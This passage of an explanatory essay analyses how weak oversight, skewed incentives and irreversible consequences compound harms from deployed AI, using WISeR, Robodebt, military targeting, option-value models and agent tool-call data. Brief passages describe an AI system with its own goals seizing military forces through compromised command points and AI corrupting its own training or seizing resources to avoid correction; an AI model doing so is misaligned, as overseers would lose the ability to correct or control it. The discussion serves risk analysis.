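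If the amount after the allowance is $1,000, a refusal earns the contractor $250, or $225 if it has the worst possible quality score. A contractor with that score could make up the loss by refusing about 11% more requests, provided the refusals were not overturned.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists other safeguards. A licensed clinician must review every refusal. CMS audits decisions and can withhold payment or expel a contractor. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like at the contractor's expense, and the contractor loses its fee if a timely resubmission or an appeal succeeds.

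These rules make careless refusals riskier, but only if someone contests the decision. A formal appeal is possible only after the doctor has provided the treatment and Medicare has denied the claim, so the doctor or patient must first risk having to pay for the treatment. If both give up, the contractor keeps its fee even if the refusal was wrong. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the clinician's review is also a weaker check if the clinician sees an AI recommendation first.

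The government's case for WISeR rests on the opposite incentive. Doctors in traditional Medicare are paid for each treatment, so some profit from unnecessary ones. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* argues that screening protects patients from the pain, bleeding and infections these procedures can cause. CMS estimates that low-value services cost Medicare up to $5.8 billion in 2022, according to Healthcare Dive. WISeR leaves the coverage rules unchanged and excludes emergencies, and doctors whose requests are nearly always approved can become exempt. The case is reasonable, and a reviewer with no stake in the savings might not look hard for waste. But when the contractor gains from refusing and the doctor gains from treating, they will reach the right decisions only if their incentives happen to balance.

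The first results show that WISeR reduced treatment, but they don't show whether patients needed the treatment they missed. Researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country over the two years before the launch and the six months after. Epidural steroid injections for back pain fell by 15% and other targeted services by about 20%, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline significantly, which suggests that the approval requirement caused the drop. The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second. Contractors may have fixed early problems, or doctors may have learned what to write in a request.

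Records released after a lawsuit by the digital-rights group EFF show that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". A high refusal rate would be expected from a contractor that profits from refusals, but also from one that receives many poor requests.

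The same records contain evidence that greed alone does not explain what happened. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the contractor for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. It said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready, even though it would earn nothing from those approvals. CMS chose not to delay the launch.

Many of the reported harms come from delay, for which contractors receive no fee. At the University of Washington's hospitals, approvals that used to take one to three days took 15 to 20 in April 2026, according to a report from Senator Cantwell's office. CMS wrote to Genzeon, the New Jersey contractor, about 459 cases still awaiting a decision letter. Genzeon took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. These delays look more like the first effect than the second, because the patient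 suffers the pain while the contractor loses at most a small part of its pay. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that anyone lost necessary care. CMS could find out by having clinicians who earn a flat fee review a random sample of requests without knowing what the contractor decided.

### Rivalry and early deployment

Competition can reward haste even when every organisation pays for its own errors. Suppose two companies can each release an AI product now or test it for another year. If both test, each earns 5. If only one releases now, it earns 8 and the other earns 2. If both release now, neither gets ahead and errors reduce each company's profit to 3. Each company earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does, so both release now and earn 3 instead of 5. AI developers that give their own staff untested models to speed up research face similar pressure.

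This outcome depends on the invented numbers. If errors cut the profit from a joint early release to 1, a company whose rival had released early would do better to wait and earn 2. Rivalry can therefore encourage caution when customers notice failures quickly and leave. It is more likely to encourage haste when the people harmed are not the customers, as in WISeR, where contractors work for CMS and patients face the delays.

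Rivalry between states is harder to restrain because a state that waits may lose a war. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, argues that once an adversary automates its forces, matching it can become a "forced move". American officials make the same argument about China. Each side can then justify its haste by pointing to the other's, even if both have overestimated the other's progress.

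### Safeguards that commanders accept and resist

Torges also explains why a military in a hurry may still invest heavily in some kinds of safety. Today a mistaken or illegal order passes through many people who can question, delay or refuse it. If autonomous systems that always obey replaced those people, a hacker, a coup plotter or an AI system with its own goals might gain control of much of the force by taking over a few points near the top.

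He draws on three kinds of safeguards that nuclear states developed. "Integrity of command" means that weapons act only on genuine orders, which they might verify with a cryptographic code. "Containment" limits how much of the force anyone can reach from a single compromised point. "Soundness of command" concerns the order itself. For example, a second person might have to approve it, or subordinates might refuse it if it is clearly illegal.

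Commanders have good reason to want the first two, which stop outsiders and rebels from taking their weapons. But they often resist checks on the soundness of their orders because these limit what they can do. Such checks usually need their consent. The model of checking effort helps explain the difference. If an enemy hijacks a fleet of drones, the commander loses the fleet, but if the commander orders an unjustified strike, other people suffer most of the harm.

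Torges argues from incentives and nuclear history, and does not count the safeguards militaries have adopted for AI. The nuclear history also shows that leaders sometimes accept limits on themselves. Hegseth's cuts to the Pentagon office for preventing accidental strikes on civilians fit the argument, but one decision is weak evidence, and he may have had other reasons. Commanders can also object that a second approval might delay a lawful order in an emergency. Even so, a military's spending on cybersecurity for its AI is little evidence of whether anyone can stop a bad order from the top. A legislature that wants such a check will probably have to require it by law.

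### Repairs and where they fail

Liability makes deployers pay for more of the harm they cause. In the model, raising the deployer's share from 4% to 25% lowers the probability of an error from 50% to 20%, so even partial liability can help a good deal. But victims must discover the error, prove it and find a defendant who can pay. Che and Spier examine firms that arrange their finances so that they cannot pay. They cite New York City, where taxi and livery accidents rose by 41% in the 1990s and many victims could not collect the damages courts had awarded them.

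Liability works differently against governments. Australia and Michigan could pay, but the money came from taxpayers rather than the officials responsible. The threat of an inquiry or of losing office may do more than damages to make officials careful. Liability can also make people too cautious. A hospital that pays for every mistake an AI tool makes, but gets no reward for the illnesses it catches, may stop using a tool that saves lives.

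Compulsory insurance gives victims a better chance of compensation when defendants cannot pay, which is one of the reasons Shavell discusses for requiring insurance or minimum assets. Insurers can also charge careless deployers more, but only if they can tell who is careless. If they cannot, insurance may weaken deployers' incentive to check for errors, because the insurer pays for them. Insurers have few past losses from which to price new uses of AI, and no insurer could cover the losses from a war. Requiring minimum assets avoids some of these problems, but it also excludes small firms that are careful.

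A better contract can remove a reward for errors. Several American states prohibit arrangements like WISeR's in commercial insurance, according to the law firm Jones Day (2025). CMS could instead pay a flat fee for each review, much as it already covers the costs of the regional contractors that process ordinary Medicare claims. But a contractor paid a flat fee earns most by reviewing quickly, and may approve everything to avoid disputes.

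CMS could also keep the current fee and add a penalty for wrong refusals. If a refusal earns $250 and auditors check one in twenty, the penalty would have to be at least $5,000 for each wrong refusal they find, or contractors would still profit from refusing wrongly. Contractors might then approve doubtful requests to be safe, so the auditors would have to penalise wrong approvals too. Changing a supplier's contract also doesn't change what the agency itself wants. In Robodebt, ministers pressed for savings, and paying the debt collectors a flat fee would not have removed that pressure.

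A regulator can impose the same testing rule on all rival companies. In the example with two companies, a fine of 4 for releasing early would make testing the better choice for each, whatever the other did. The regulator would need authority over both companies and the ability to tell whether they had tested. Rival states have no such regulator, and an agreement between them would require each to verify the other's software, which is much easier to hide than a missile.

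## What makes a consequence irreversible, and when that justifies waiting

Fines, damages and better contracts mostly take effect after somebody has found an error, and they repair only harm that money can make up for. That includes money collected on a false debt, which a government can refund with interest, but not a death. If the harm would be permanent, it may be better to learn more before using the system.

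### How harm becomes permanent

Death is the clearest example of an irreversible consequence, and serious injury is often nearly as irreversible. The Israeli army could have stopped using Lavender at any time, but that would not have brought back anyone killed because of its errors. An AI system can therefore be easy to withdraw even though the harm it does is irreversible. Most arguments for waiting concern whether an organisation can withdraw the system, so they apply better to some permanent harms than to others.

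Released information is permanent because nobody can find every copy. A hospital whose chatbot leaks a patient's records can delete its own files and pay compensation, but it cannot make strangers forget what they read. The same applies to model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. A company can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, everyone who downloaded them can keep using the model. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but copies were circulating publicly within two weeks. Some of the harm from a release fades as better models appear, but instructions for making a poison will still work in ten years.

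A decision can become final in law, when the time for an appeal runs out, or in practice, when a successful appeal can no longer undo the harm. Suppose an agency's AI wrongly cancels a tenant's housing benefit and the landlord evicts her. A tribunal may restore the benefit a year later, but by then another family lives in the flat. Even a purely financial loss can become final, as it probably did for the MiDAS victims whom Michigan's settlement left out.

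Institutions can also lose the staff they need to work without AI. If a tax office replaces 200 case officers with software and discovers a serious fault five years later, it can switch off the software in a minute, but hiring and training new officers may take years, and the people who could have taught them have retired. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change in society practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. The tax office's loss of staff does not meet that test, because a determined government could rebuild the office. But a taxpayer who needs a refund this month cannot wait years, so the harm to that person may still be irreversible.

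### Sunstein's two meanings

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but it hardly calls for special precautions.

Sunstein finds two more useful meanings of irreversibility in debates about the environment. One is lost flexibility, when an action closes off choices that people may want once they know more. The other is the loss of something unique, such as a species, that nothing else can truly replace. Such a loss need not be infinitely bad, but it differs in kind from losing money.

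A city that signs a ten-year contract for an AI system loses flexibility but nothing unique. An AI agent that deletes the only recordings of a dead language destroys something unique, even if no decision depended on them. The risk of losing flexibility supports a definite policy, which is to give something up now to keep choices open. When the risk is to something unique, decision-makers need only recognise what kind of loss they are risking. A death is a loss of this kind, so a calculation that represents it as a number leaves something out. Governments still have to make such calculations when they decide how much to spend on safer roads, and refusing to count deaths at all would probably make their decisions worse.

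In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) derives what he calls the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle from the idea of lost flexibility. Under this principle, when a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should give something up now to keep the option of preventing it later, even though they may choose not to use that option. They might accept a slower launch, for example, or fund a backup system. The principle does not specify how much they should give up, which depends on what they could learn and how much they would lose in the meantime.

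### What waiting is worth

Two papers from 1974 formalized the idea mathematically. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher imagined authorities deciding whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or log it, without yet knowing what each choice was worth. If they preserve the forest, they can still log it later, but they cannot restore a virgin forest after logging it. Arrow and Fisher concluded, in a passage Sunstein quotes, that the expected benefits of an irreversible decision "should be adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails". Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) examined a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He showed that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner does not mind risk.

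The same reasoning applies to an agency deciding whether to deploy an AI system now or one period later. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that deploying now earns 10 in the first period. In the second period the system earns 30 if it is safe, which has a probability of 0.7, and loses 60 if it is dangerous, which has a probability of 0.3. If the agency cannot withdraw the system, deploying now is worth:

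10 + 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 60 = 13

The result is positive, so a simple comparison of costs and benefits favours going ahead. But suppose the agency would find out during the first period whether the system is dangerous, even without using it. It could then wait, and deploy only a safe system:

0.7 × 30 = 21

Waiting is better by 8, which is the option value. If the agency could deploy now and withdraw the system on learning that it was dangerous, it would also keep the first 10, for a total of 31. The ability to withdraw is therefore worth up to 10 to the agency, since without it the agency would wait and get 21.

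The agency gets the 30 from a safe system whether it waits or launches irreversibly, so the 30 does not affect that choice. Waiting gives up a certain 10 to avoid a possible loss of 60. If the probability of danger were below one in six, the agency should deploy at once even if it could not undo the launch, so irreversibility alone does not justify waiting.

The figure of 31 also depends on the harm starting only after the agency has learned of the danger. If a dangerous system also caused harm of 20 in the first period, the total would fall to 25. This is closer to the case of a targeting system, where the first evidence of a fault may be a wrongful strike.

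Waiting has option value only if it brings information. The OECD guide *Quasi-option value* states that delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce the uncertainty. If an agency can learn whether the AI system is dangerous only by using it, waiting leaves the agency with the same gamble one period later. That gamble is worth 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 60 = 3, compared with 13 for deploying now, so the agency loses 10 by waiting.

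A trial may be better than either. Suppose the agency deploys the system at one tenth of full scale, and that this is enough to reveal any danger. It earns 1 in the first period. If the system is safe, the agency expands it and earns the full 30. If the system is dangerous, the agency cannot withdraw the trial, but it loses only 6:

1 + 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 6 = 20.2

Running a trial first is nearly as good as waiting for free information. Even if its evidence is imperfect, the trial is worth more than deploying everywhere at once as long as it reveals a real danger more than about 56% of the time. The same threshold applies to waiting for the results of a laboratory test.

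Economists have found exceptions to the general argument. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that irreversibility favours caution in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later. The effect can also be small. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which the prospect of learning more justified some extra conservation, but mattered much less than getting the ordinary estimates of the forest's benefits right. An agency considering an AI system may likewise gain more from better estimating the danger than from refining its theory of when to wait.

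### Delay can be irreversible too

The agency that waits never recovers the 10 it could have earned. *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002) uses this kind of loss as part of its case against strong versions of the precautionary principle, which call for regulation whenever an activity might cause harm, even if the evidence is speculative. Taken literally, such a rule forbids every choice, including doing nothing. For example, it would forbid both releasing an untested medicine and delaying it, because either could harm patients.

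The objection applies even to military AI. If AI could have prevented the school strike in Minab, as Albergotti's sources suggested, a blanket delay of military AI could also lead to deaths. A state that pauses may also lose an advantage over its rivals that it cannot regain.

Regulators therefore have to count the permanent losses from waiting as well as those from deploying. In the example, waiting is better by 8, so deploying now would be the better choice if the delay caused a further permanent loss of more than 8. Even so, an agency that postpones a tool that saves clerks an hour a day loses those hours only for the length of the delay, while the losses from a harmful system that it cannot withdraw continue. But deaths during the delay are as permanent as deaths the system causes, and the benefits of a tool that saves lives deserve the same weight as its harms.

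### Which sectors should adopt first

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the MIT economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) extend the reasoning in the simple example from one agency making one decision to a whole economy. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some sectors cannot switch back.

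Nobody knows in advance whether a disaster will come. Society learns by the passage of time alone, so each year without a disaster makes one less likely, however few sectors have switched. A sector should switch when:

gain in output now > μ × λ × η × loss if it cannot switch back

Here μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever come, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the probability that the sector would be stuck. The loss includes the damage and the output that the old technology would have produced from then on.

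Adoption is therefore slow at first and speeds up later. In their illustration, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, it would take 20 years on average to arrive, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows by 2% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one grows by 2.6% and almost 60 when it grows by 3.8%.

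In the model, a technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly. Damage rises with capability, so faster growth also makes a disaster worse. And when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a few years of delay sacrifice relatively little of them. This result holds only if the damage exceeds what the technology produces. In sectors where the damage would be smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

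These periods depend heavily on the starting point. With the slower growth rate, the formula gives no adoption for about 18 years, partly because the two technologies start equally good and early adopters would gain almost nothing. If the new technology started 20% better, the first sectors would switch after about three years, although full adoption would still take about 35. The illustration therefore supports adopting the technology last in the most dangerous sectors more strongly than it supports any particular timetable.

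Without regulation, companies would switch to the new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A uniform tax on the new technology would delay adoption in every sector without changing the order. The ideal tax differs by sector and rises with both the probability that a sector can't switch back and the damage its companies don't bear. If such taxes are impractical, a regulator can let low-damage sectors choose freely and ban the technology in the others until a set date.

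This supports treating some uses of AI more strictly than others, as long as regulators can estimate the damage in each deployment domain. The model fits these domains better than it fits whole sectors.

### Learning through use

Much of the case for delay depends on the assumption that society can learn about a technology without using it. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology becomes widespread, but they accept that society might learn more from early adoption. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), by the University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans, models that possibility. In the model, the probability that society discovers a harmful AI's harms in the first of two periods equals the rate of adoption, so society learns nothing if nobody uses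 the AI.

Being able to reverse adoption gives a planner reason to adopt sooner. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 10 in each period but, if harmful, also does damage of 30 in each period. If the planner can't learn whether it is harmful, adoption is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below one third. But if full adoption in the first period reveals whether the AI is harmful, the planner can stop in the second. A planner who cares about both periods almost equally should then adopt up to a probability of nearly one half. At one half, the expected loss of 5 in the first period equals the expected gain of 5 in the second, when the planner continues only if the AI is harmless.

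Gans concludes that when adoption is irreversible, a planner optimistic enough to adopt AI without further evidence should start more slowly, to avoid being stuck with a harmful system. But a pessimistic planner who would otherwise reject AI may have reason to adopt some in order to learn, unless harm is so likely that good news would not change the decision.

Gans's assumption greatly weakens the case for the small trial. If a trial at one tenth scale has only a 10% chance of revealing a danger, it is worth about 5.6 in the earlier example, well below the 13 from deploying everywhere. Even the best starting scale, about 78%, would be worth only 13.9. So the value of a trial depends on whether a few users can reveal the problem. A few hundred scans may be enough to expose a faulty medical image reader. But a social media algorithm, as Gans notes, may seem harmless at first and change how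 people behave only after wide deployment.

Wide use does not guarantee quick learning either. A 2024 column by Gans in Business & Finance gives the example of two Thomas Midgley inventions, leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon. The lead poisoned people and Freon damaged the ozone layer, but people used both for decades before governments banned them. Robodebt ran at full scale for years while evidence against it accumulated. Under weak oversight, rapid adoption can therefore cause harm without leading to the correction that is supposed to justify adopting rapidly.

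In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both through use and over time. They recommend a cap on the scale of a technology that the regulator raises as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. A developer who expects bad news may stay below the cap, which benefits society, and an overconfident one cannot go above it.

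They prove that no other rule in their model offers a better worst-case guarantee when the regulator does not know how the developer learns or exactly what it wants. But the model assumes that the developer gains when society gains and loses when society loses, though not necessarily by the same amount. A contractor that profits from wrongful refusals does not fit that assumption. Such a developer might stay below the cap because demand is weak, not because it is cautious.

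### How often AI agents take irreversible actions

These models treat a technology as a single choice, but an AI agent makes many small ones. An agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of such tools, by customers who had built products on Claude. Claude classified each call from the surrounding instructions and conversation, and rated 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, as irreversible. Anthropic's example is sending an email to a customer.

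About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% seemed to involve a human in some way. The 73% is probably too high, because Anthropic found that Claude sometimes classified calls as involving a human when they did not.

The 0.8% is a rough estimate for one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the underlying data. Some of the actions were probably tests, and Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version of the code. The sample also consists of single calls, so long programming jobs are counted many times.

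Even if few actions are irreversible, many tasks can include one. If a task takes 100 actions and each has an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of tasks will include at least one irreversible action. The real share is probably lower because irreversible actions tend to cluster, as when an agent sends hundreds of emails. The calculation also gives a clumsy email the same weight as the loss of a patient database. A series of actions can also be irreversible even if each seems harmless alone. For example, an agent might switch off a backup, which someone can switch on again, and later delete a file that the backup would have saved.

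Anthropic also studied how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and highly experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That may work well for a long programming job, but stepping in can't recall an email the agent has already sent, so irreversible actions need to be checked beforehand.

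Anthropic argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. If the 0.8% estimate is about right, a rule limited to irreversible actions would require only roughly eight approvals per 1,000 actions. But the software would have to recognise those actions before taking them, and Anthropic's classifier worked from actions that agents had already chosen.

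### Ways to make actions reversible

A delay between a decision and its effect gives people time to cancel the decision, but only if the delay is longer than it takes to detect a mistake. An agency that wants to seize someone's wages could first send them a letter explaining why and wait 60 days, which gives the person most likely to know of a mistake a chance to report it. Sixty days would not be enough for a fault that shows up only in a year's statistics. Delays also hurt people who need a quick decision, so it makes sense to delay taking money away but not paying it out.

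Backups can undo deletions and bad edits if the agent has no permission to change the backups and somebody has tested that they work. They cannot undo a leak of information. An organisation can also preserve the skills it would need to work without AI. The tax office could have people decide one case in ten without AI, so that it would still have trained officers if it had to switch off the software. This would cost the salaries of about 20 of its original 200 officers. The office could also check the AI's work against these officers' independent decisions.

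Staged release limits the harm from a mistake while people learn about a system. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator either allow a release or require a trial with a limited number of users, then use the trial's results to approve or withdraw the system. They prefer this to a tax on expected harm because developers may be more optimistic than the public, and a regulator cannot observe what developers believe. Their example of a voluntary trial is Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted trial schemes since Britain introduced one in 2015.

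A trial can miss dangers that appear only at full scale or come from criminals who were not among the first users. The developer must also keep the weights private, because it cannot withdraw a model once others have copies of them. Somebody also has to be willing to stop a popular product when the results are bad. Guerreiro and colleagues assume a regulator that acts for society, but the Robodebt ministers had reasons to keep the scheme going.

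Rights of appeal make decisions reversible, but they work best when the appeal suspends the decision. A tenant whose benefit continues until the hearing keeps her flat. Under WISeR, by contrast, a formal appeal cannot help a patient who went without the treatment. But if every appeal suspends the decision, some people will appeal only to gain time. Appeals also correct one case at a time, as they did under Robodebt, so an agency needs someone who counts successful appeals and can halt the system when they indicate a common fault.

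Some actions cannot be undone. The US military could recall the force it had sent to intercept the Chinese ship, but nobody can recall a missile after it has hit a school, or model weights after thousands of people have downloaded them. The remaining options are to check beforehand, limit the number of actions, or not act. Suppose 1% of the entries on a list of 1,000 targets are wrong. If a military strikes all of them at once, it should expect ten wrongful strikes. If it strikes 100 and examines the results before continuing, it should expect one wrongful strike before it has a chance to find the fault.

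The pause does not protect the people in the first wrongly chosen building. It also gives the enemy time to move or hide, which is one reason militaries strike many targets at once. A commander who cannot accept a pause has to check the list before the first strike and leave out any targets that nobody has had time to check.

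## How the three conditions combine

A check before an action and a quick response after it prevent different parts of the harm. A simple formula keeps the two parts separate:

yearly loss = λ × [h × T × (1 − ρ) + K]

Here λ is the number of errors per year, h is the harm each error does per day until somebody stops it, and T is the detection time in days. ρ is the repairable share of that harm, and K is harm already complete when the error occurs. Weak oversight lengthens T. Distorted incentives raise λ, because an organisation that suffers little of the harm puts less effort into checking, and they may lengthen T too. Irreversibility lowers ρ or raises K.

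Suppose an agency's AI makes 20 errors a year, each causing one unit of harm a day. The agency stops each error after ten days and repairs 90% of the harm. None of the harm is immediate (K = 0). The table shows what happens as conditions get worse.

| Situation | λ | T | ρ | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 10 | 0.9 | 20 |
| Slow detection | 20 | 100 | 0.9 | 200 |
| No repair | 20 | 10 | 0 | 200 |
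| Slow detection and no repair | 20 | 100 | 0 | 2,000 |
| The same, with twice as many errors | 40 | 100 | 0 | 4,000 |

On their own, slow detection and the lack of repair each add 180 to the loss, and doubling the errors adds 20. These separate effects total 380, but the three changes together add 3,980. This fits the stronger version of the claim, that the conditions do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. However, the formula is not evidence for that claim, because any formula that multiplies its terms will give this result. Supporting the claim requires evidence that real harms combine this way, and some do not.

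### Where multiplication fails

If most of the harm is immediate, faster detection prevents little of it. If each error in the fourth row of the table also caused an immediate, permanent harm of 1,000, the yearly loss would rise to 22,000. Cutting detection time from 100 days to ten would lower it only to 20,200, or by 8%. A check that caught half of the errors beforehand would lower it to 11,000.

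Detecting an error afterwards can still help if the errors share a cause. If one outdated database caused all 20 errors, finding the fault after the first could prevent the other 19. This reduces the number of errors (lowers λ) but doesn't help the first victim.

At the other extreme, if all the harm is repairable, the formula gives a loss of zero however long detection takes. Weak oversight then matters only if it also prevents repair, which it often does. An error can't be repaired until someone notices it, and by then the records may be gone or a deadline may have passed, as happened to the MiDAS victims whom the settlement excluded. Suppose the agency can repair all the harm within ten days but only half of it after 100. Slow detection then raises the loss from zero to 1,000. In such a case weak oversight causes the irreversibility, so it makes little sense to treat the two as separate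 risks.

The formula also assumes that an error does the same harm every day. A false entry that people keep copying into other databases may do more each day. If the daily harm starts at 1 and doubles every ten days, the total is 10 after ten days and 10,230 after 100, compared with 100 if the daily harm stayed the same. Growth like this can't continue forever, but while it lasts, a short delay adds much more harm than the formula implies.

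### Christiano's definition of low stakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, also defines low stakes by combining the size of a harm with the time needed to correct it. In his definition, a situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of an AI's decisions and care only about its average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

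In the formal version, an AI makes N decisions in a row. D is the largest difference that any single decision can make to the final outcome, assuming that the AI behaves as it should at every later step. The latency k is the number of decisions that pass before people can train the AI on the results of an earlier one. The goal is an outcome that falls short of a well-behaved AI's by at most:

a constant × D × k × √N

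(Christiano writes ρ for D and T for N.) Suppose an AI makes a million decisions, each worth at most 1, and the constant is 1. If k is 10, the shortfall is at most 10,000, or 1% of what is at stake. If k is 1,000, the limit is a million, which is everything at stake, so the guarantee is worthless. Slow correction can therefore make small decisions high-stakes. The guarantee is equally worthless if k stays at 10 but a handful of the decisions are each worth up to 100.

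Latency is the number of decisions, rather than days, that pass before a fault is corrected. If correction takes 30 days, a benefits office that makes 200 decisions a day will make 6,000 in the meantime, and a chatbot that answers a million questions a day will answer 30 million. D excludes harm that later good decisions would repair, so a payment that arrives a day late hardly counts, while a death counts in full.

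Christiano wanted to isolate part of a research problem. If the stakes are low, developers can train an AI on the decisions it actually faces, and when circumstances change, it may behave badly for a while without doing much damage. The remaining problem is to find a good objective to train it on. Researchers can prove such a limit on the damage only for models that are mathematically simpler than neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for neural networks too.

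The definition depends on oversight because it requires that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources, which would prevent people from correcting them. Christiano also warns that even when stakes are low, a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people do not understand. Most Robodebt debts were modest, and changing the calculation would not have taken long, but the government kept using it for years. This suggests that the time needed to retrain or reprogram a system is only the minimum value of k.

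### Perrow's normal accidents

In some systems, people have almost no time to correct anything. The sociologist Charles Perrow began studying these systems after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In the encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal*, he explains that the operators could easily have handled any one of the four failures that occurred there. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. Over half of the core melted, and the rest might have melted too without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

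Perrow attributes such accidents to two properties. Interactive complexity means that failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that the parts affect one another so quickly that there is little time to step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so engineers may understand a failure and still be unable to stop it. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a dean can delay or retract a bad decision. When a system has both properties, people need longer to understand an error and have less time to do so. Perrow calls serious accidents in such systems "normal" because he concludes that they are inevitable, though rare.

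Adding safeguards may not help, because they make a system more complex. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives the example of Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. He recommends abandoning, shrinking or redesigning systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

Few of the best-known disasters fit the theory, however, even by Perrow's own account. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he does not count Chernobyl and Fukushima as normal accidents, because the people in charge had not tried hard to be safe. Fukushima's operator eventually admitted that it had ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis. Complexity and coupling made these disasters worse, but the cause was bad management, which better oversight and incentives might have prevented.

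*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that anyone applying Perrow's theory to an AI system must explain which interactions matter. The false report about the Chinese ship does not obviously fit the theory. In the known chain of events, it passed from a chatbot to an analyst to commanders, and a second reader could have understood the mistake. Groups of AI agents fit the theory better. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that errors may spread faster among closely connected agents if each relies on the others even when their actions do harm.

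### High-reliability organisations

Some organisations do dangerous work at great speed and rarely have a disaster. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) examines how American aircraft carriers do this with young crews that turn over almost completely about every 40 months.

Before each landing, the crew must adjust four engines that control the cables used to stop the aircraft. A setting that is too high can tear out the aircraft's hook, and one that is too low can let the aircraft roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams set the engines in different compartments, two other stations repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people listen for mistakes. Experienced crew members estimated that six or seven serious errors had occurred across the US fleet in 20 years. Rochlin and colleagues put the rate at about one in a million settings.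 In the loss formula, K is large here, so the crews keep λ very small.

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck who sees a danger must halt flight operations without first asking a superior, and nobody punishes a sailor for being wrong. This helps with a dilemma that Perrow thought might be insoluble. A tightly coupled system needs central control because there is no time to consult, but if it is also complex, it needs local judgement because only the people on the spot can see what is going wrong. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes the solution as central control of goals and culture, with decisions left to people lower down.

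Critics doubt that these organisations refute Perrow. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that the systems in the studies were not tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe because its designers divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. But Leveson and colleagues also criticise Perrow's classification of industries, which puts nuclear weapons and aircraft among the most accident-prone systems even though both have had few accidents of the feared kind. They say that how tightly a system is coupled depends on its design, and that engineers often accept tight coupling because it is more efficient.

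Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, also object that the incentives on a carrier change in war. In peacetime, landing aircraft safely is the main goal, so putting safety first requires little sacrifice. In war, safety competes with speed and the aims of the campaign. The carriers are therefore good evidence that careful prior checks can work, but weaker evidence that a military in a hurry will do them.

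Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, applies this research to AI. He argues that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI must together function as a high-reliability organisation. They would study near misses and treat a long period without failures as a sign that they were not looking hard enough. They would also seek several interpretations of anything odd, keep a small group fully aware of what the system was doing, practise improvising and let anyone stop operations. Dietterich says nobody should deploy the AI if the surrounding organisation cannot achieve this.

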